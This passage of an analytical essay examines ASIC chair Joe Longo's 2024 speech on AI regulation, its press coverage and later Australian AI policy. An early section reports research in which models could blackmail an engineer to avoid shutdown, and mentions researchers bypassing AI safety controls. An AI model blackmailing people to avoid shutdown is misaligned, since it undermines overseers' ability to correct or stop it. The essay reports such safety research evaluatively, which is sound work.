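Longo briefly considered three possible solutions. The first was red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix the weaknesses. The second was an "AI constitution", which he described as a set of built-in rules that the AI "must follow" and that might make the AI easier to understand. Against both, he cited evidence that researchers had bypassed the safety controls of several AI models.

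That is a reason to doubt that either method is sufficient, but little reason to abandon red-teaming, which is meant to find such failures. However, neither method is aimed at most of Longo's scenarios. For example, a lender needs to compare a credit model's results across groups to find out whether it treats some of them unfairly.

Developers also mean something different by a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published two years after the speech, describes itself as a "detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior". It runs to about 20,000 words, and Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, as Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discussed in *Scaling Laws*. The document influences what the model learns, but it is not a separate set of rules that blocks forbidden outputs. Readers can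 use it to learn what Anthropic wanted from Claude, but not why Claude gave a particular answer.

There is now some evidence that the method works. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional dilemmas where, for example, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AI behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

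In another experiment, they trained a model on examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to about 3% when the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting. However, training on cases close to the test did not improve the model's behaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues therefore give good evidence that a constitution can improve behaviour, but their results don't support Longo's phrase "must follow". The results also concern Claude, and a conventional credit-scoring model cannot learn from a constitution.

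Longo's third possibility, which he associated with the European Union, was to require firms to assess risks before using AI. This would fill the gap in existing law most directly, but he doubted that it would work unless the assessment dealt with the kinds of questions he had been asking. ASIC's review later supported this doubt. Some licensees used identity-checking software developed overseas. They recognised that it might miss fraudsters and had staff review failed checks, but they did not identify the risk that it might wrongly reject some groups of Australians more often than others.

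Firms could complete a compulsory assessment just as narrowly. That risk remained in September 2026, when *AI risk report warns financial services against tick-box governance* (Martin, 2026) covered a study by the Actuaries Institute and UTS that found AI governance still lagging in financial services.

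## How the speech was reported and what followed

Journalists gave Longo's speech opposite headlines, even at the same outlet. iTnews published both *ASIC asks for specific laws around AI misuse* and *ASIC: AI is not the Wild West*. ASIC's own document supported both readings. ASIC warned in the title that current regulation "may not be sufficient", but used "AI is not the Wild West" as the first subheading. The key points ASIC printed above the text covered existing duties and enforcement but left out Longo's doubts about prevention.

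### What the trade press emphasised

Reports of the speech in the financial trade press differed. In *AI is not the 'Wild West'*, published in Financial Standard, Walker (2024) reported that Longo believed existing obligations "remain robust". In the published text, Longo said only that new technology does not change those obligations, and unchanged obligations may still be inadequate.

Libatique's article in Insurance Business, *ASIC Chair Joe Longo raises concerns about AI regulations*, stressed the gaps in the rules and opened with Longo's concerns about whether they were adequate. It also put red-teaming, AI constitutions and risk assessments under the heading "Recommendations", although Longo had expressed doubts about all three.

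*Use of AI in advice under ASIC scrutiny* (Dew, 2024), in Money Management, led with ASIC's review of AI in financial advice, only one of the four sectors ASIC was examining. That focus was useful to financial advisers, who were already being offered products such as an AI avatar that helps prepare advice. The most balanced account, Martin's *ASIC chair addresses AI regulation challenges at UTS symposium* in Australian Broker, covered both of Longo's claims.

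### A call for AI laws that is not in the text

According to the first iTnews story, Longo said ASIC could already punish insider trading or market manipulation by an AI, but that AI-specific laws would be more likely to prevent and deter it. The published speech contains no such statement and does not mention insider trading. Longo asked whether the rules on outsourcing would have prevented the harm done by a rogue AI investment manager, and left the question open. He came closest to asking for new law at the end, when he spoke of shoring up the framework "where it needs further development", which could mean legislation or better guidance.

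ASIC marked the published text "check against delivery", so Longo may have said more aloud. But iTnews reported the supposed call for new laws in its own words, and its direct quotations all closely follow the published text. The reporter probably inferred the call from Longo's remark that current laws might punish harm without preventing it. The inference is understandable, but Longo pointed out when discussing compulsory risk assessments that an AI-specific law could fail to prevent harm too.

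Other outlets repeated the claim. Public Spectrum also attributed to Longo the view that specific laws would work better. HR Career went further, in a story that closely resembles the one in iTnews.

The iTnews reporter had added a comparison with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions made about people solely by automated means. Longo had not mentioned the regulation, and his only point about Europe concerned risk assessments. HR Career, which linked to the speech, nevertheless attributed a similar comparison to ASIC. It also said ASIC saw a need for Australia to consider aligning its approach with global standards.

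Law firms, academics and consumer groups seem to have published little criticism of the speech. Longo had made few proposals for them to dispute, and the government's plan to consult on guardrails was a more obvious target. The closest thing to an expert response came four months later, at an event ASIC helped organise.

### The Senate and the regulators' symposium

Longo spoke about AI at least twice on 21 May 2024. In his opening statement to a Senate inquiry (Longo, 2024, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, 21 May 2024*), he said that directors' duties and general licensing obligations were technology-neutral and continued to protect consumers and investors, and that ASIC would enforce them "as it always has". He did not ask for new law or repeat his doubts about prevention, although ASIC's written submission to the inquiry raised those doubts.

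That evening he sounded more open to change. In *Opening remarks at the ASIC UTS AI Regulators Symposium*, Longo (2024) recalled his January speech and spoke of a divide between "the regulation we have and the regulation we need". He saw a growing consensus in Australia for a strong regulatory framework.

He also rejected the idea that AI was too complex to understand, arguing that people had made it, so it could "by definition, be understood". In January he had quoted Amodei saying almost the opposite. The new argument is weak, since people also make financial markets without fully understanding them. He concluded that governments and regulators had to ensure that AI systems were explainable, which was more consistent with the earlier speech.

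Earlier that day, 40 experts from regulators, industry, civil society, law and technology had met for a private roundtable. UTS Human Technology Institute's *ASIC x UTS* (2024) summarised their views. Participants estimated that existing law suitably covered 63% of AI harms, and thought the other 37% needed major law reform or new legislation.

These percentages measure opinion, not how often the law works. The question also did not separate laws that prevent harm from laws that punish it or compensate victims, which was the distinction Longo had drawn. Still, the participants broadly supported his first claim, and their account of the obstacles to enforcement supported his second:

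- People have to bring claims themselves, but may not know their rights or that anyone has broken the law.
- Evidence is hard to gather, and it is hard to prove that an AI system caused a loss.
- Regulators need more money and technical skill.
- Responsibilities overlap between regulators, which can delay action.

Participants ranked uncertainty about whether existing laws applied to AI harms as the biggest barrier to addressing those harms. Poor understanding of how existing legal duties applied to AI systems ranked second, and ignorance of the harms among organisations using AI ranked third. A lack of resources for regulators ranked fifth. If that ranking is right, guidance and test cases could achieve a good deal without a new act, but they would not help much with the 37% of harms that participants thought existing law did not suit.

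The group also wanted modern privacy law, stronger penalties, class actions and disclosure to consumers when an AI system affects a decision about them. Some participants suggested banning certain uses of AI, as the EU had done. Others preferred the Swiss approach of working out how existing laws apply and finding the gaps before reforming anything. Longo had tried to do something similar in January.

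### Longo's caution about new rules

At a 2024 summit held by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons (now Mallesons), Longo said Australia should not rush into new prescriptive rules, according to the firm's *Why Australia's Corporate Regulator isn't rushing to regulate AI*.

He gave his reasons more fully at a banking conference on 23 July 2025. In *AI: A blueprint for better banking?*, Longo (2025) said that his position, and ASIC's, was that "we should not rush into more AI regulation". He said existing laws already supplied some guardrails, and argued that narrowly targeted rules tend to become complex and therefore harder to understand, follow and enforce. Firms then spend more on "compliance lawyers than coders", he argued, and innovation suffers.

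Longo accepted that new regulation might be needed, but in the meantime he wanted regulators to use their powers more boldly and find out how far technology-neutral law would "flex". He warned that AI could make it harder for regulators to gather information and identify systemic harm, a worry about opacity similar to the one he had raised in 2024. ASIC had reviewed 40 market intermediaries and found gaps in governance similar to those among the 23 licensees in its first review.

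Reporters again chose different parts of the speech. Derwin's *ASIC's Joe Longo warns banks 'cutting edge AI can't leave customers bleeding'*, in Capital Brief, presented it as a warning to proceed carefully or face litigation. AAP's *Banks told to make AI work for people, not against them* put more emphasis on the danger that extra rules would discourage innovation. Both accounts were fair, since Longo had told the banks they would "get in trouble" if they used technology irresponsibly.

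Three weeks later he told the 2025 King & Wood Mallesons summit, "I don't see AI as an enforcement issue," as quoted in Capital Brief's *ASIC chair Joe Longo favours light touch approach to AI regulation* (2025). That remark is harder to reconcile with his warning. He also called AI a phenomenon the whole of society was grappling with. King & Wood Mallesons' *DFS2025 Registration* (2025) advertised his session as one about private capital, so this may not have been a carefully prepared position on AI. He agreed with the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, that regulation should proceed cautiously, but criticised the commission for not analysing AI's risks and opportunities in detail.

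The change in Longo's position between January 2024 and 2025 was substantial, but it looks like a change of emphasis rather than of view. He did not call for AI-specific laws in the 2024 text, and he did not rule them out in 2025. In 2024 he used the speed of AI's development as a reason to doubt that existing law was enough, whereas in 2025 he used it as a reason not to write new law for every advance. By then he also gave much more weight to the cost of regulation, and he described simplifying regulation as one of his "pet projects".

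Longo did not answer his 2024 question of whether existing law is enough for AI, though. Targeted rules are costly and hard to enforce, which is a good reason to be careful about adding them, but this does not show that broad duties prevent harm.

### The end of mandatory guardrails

The government took a similar position on 2 December 2025, when it published its National AI Plan. It would build on Australia's "robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks", as quoted in IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, and would not introduce the mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI that it had explored in 2024. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* confirmed that there would be no separate AI act either. A new AI Safety Institute would monitor and test AI and share information about its capabilities, risks and harms.

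The arguments in favour were mostly economic. The law firm MinterEllison thought the government had chosen light regulation to speed up investment and innovation. Mallesons' *Australia's AI Plan* noted that companies would face a smaller compliance burden, although they would still need to govern their AI responsibly and consult workers affected by it. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported that supporters praised the focus on innovation and economic opportunity. These are reasons to avoid the cost of guardrails, but they don't address whether existing law can prevent harm.

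Critics focused on that problem. Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2025) said the plan reflected a lack of desire to regulate large technology companies' systems "before they harm people". The group, whose chair had spoken at the 2024 regulators' symposium, wanted separate AI legislation. It welcomed the plan's support for stronger regulators, privacy reform and a say for workers, but saw these as aspirations without firm commitments. Experts quoted by IDM warned that relying on existing law exposed organisations to risks from automated decisions in high-stakes settings, which would include Longo's example of a biased credit model.

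A later article, reposted by QOSHE as *Australia's national plan says existing laws are enough to regulate AI* (2025), called the reliance on existing law "false hope", citing cyber crime involving deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation. These harms are serious but are weaker evidence for guardrails, because a criminal who already ignores fraud law is much less likely to follow a rule on testing AI than a lender that wants to keep its licence.

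*Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) called the decision "a major reversal". The government certainly changed direction, although it had only committed to considering guardrails. The word "robust" is hard to reconcile with the government's January 2024 finding that existing laws probably did not adequately prevent AI harms. The institute's testing could help regulators notice problems sooner, but it would not require a lender to test a credit model before using it.

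### ASIC under Sarah Court

Longo left ASIC in 2026. In his last speech as chair, he called for a ban on unlicensed communications about superannuation, according to Finance Magnates' *Watchdogs need to both bark and bite*. Cold callers and online marketers had steered savers into worthless schemes, and some people who signed up for a free check of their super had lost their life savings. Longo was evidently willing to ask for a specific new rule when he could point to victims, but he had no comparable Australian evidence about AI in January 2024.

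Longo's deputy, Sarah Court, succeeded him. She told bankers on 17 June that ASIC was still concerned that governance lagged behind the adoption of AI, according to ASIC's transcript (2026). She also said that ASIC was "very rarely in court" with banks over a bold innovation. Its cases were usually about basic failures, such as not paying the promised interest or not answering a customer's request for hardship assistance. This suggests that AI had not yet become a major source of litigation for ASIC. But the shortage of cases is weak evidence of little harm, because ASIC would find harm from an opaque system the hardest to detect.

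Much of ASIC's new guidance on AI in 2026 was about defending against attackers who use it. On 8 May, ASIC urged all licensees and market participants to strengthen their cybersecurity. Its *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026) called the most advanced AI models a "step-change in capability" but said they did not change the fundamentals of good cyber resilience. Regulation Tomorrow's *ASIC urges immediate cyber resilience measures amid rising AI driven threats* (2026) noted that the letter reminded firms to treat cyber resilience as a core licensing obligation, not just a matter for the IT department.

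ASIC was using existing law much as Longo had proposed when he discussed RI Advice. *The clock is at a minute to midnight* (Steenkamp, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports a $2.5 million enforcement outcome against FIIG Securities for cybersecurity failures under its general licence obligations. This gave ASIC a stronger example than RI Advice, which had received no penalty.

On 30 April, APRA called for a "step-change" in how banks, insurers and superannuation trustees managed AI risks. In August, APRA and ASIC published an information paper on advanced AI with a checklist for boards and executives (ASIC, 2026). The joint work matters because ASIC cannot enforce the licensing duty on risk management against most of the firms APRA supervises.

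ASIC turned to firms' own use of AI in its corporate plan for 2026–27 (ASIC, 2026), published on 26 August. It said it would monitor banks' growing use of AI for harms or risks to consumers. It would also tackle AI-driven market manipulation, including deepfakes and misinformation, partly by using generative AI itself. The plan covers people who use AI to deceive investors, but it is less clear whether it would cover unintended manipulation by a system like Longo's investment manager.

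Court wrote in the plan that ASIC would identify risks "before harm becomes entrenched". This aim is more modest than preventing harm altogether, and probably more realistic for a regulator that does not approve AI systems before firms use them.

In November, ASIC made harm from "poorly implemented technologies, including AI and automated systems" one of its enforcement priorities for 2027 (ASIC's priorities page, 2026). Court was particularly concerned about systems that make inappropriate decisions or stop customers getting help. She said access to a human reviewer mattered most when people were complaining, responding to a scam or seeking financial assistance (Martin, 2026, *Regulator puts bank cost-of-living misconduct atop 2027 priorities*). ASIC was now threatening enforcement over the lack of recourse that had worried Longo in 2024, although it still had no AI-specific rule requiring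 human review.

At the same time, ASIC promised to reduce the burden on business by sending firms 15% fewer notices for thematic reviews in 2026–27. Its 2024 study of licensees' AI was a thematic review. The cut won't necessarily reduce ASIC's reviews of AI, since it plans to review the banks' use of it, but it leaves less room for similar reviews elsewhere.

By December, marketers were also using AI to make the superannuation sales calls that Longo had wanted to restrict. ASIC released recordings of bots cold-calling Australians about their super and warned that AI allowed marketers to reach far more people (Recamara, 2026, *AI bots now cold-calling Australians about their super, ASIC warns*). ASIC had described this kind of unlicensed marketing in its corporate plan as outside the existing regulatory perimeter. It can pursue licensed advisers who buy the leads, but the licensing duties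 central to Longo's 2024 argument do not bind an unlicensed caller, whether a person or a bot.
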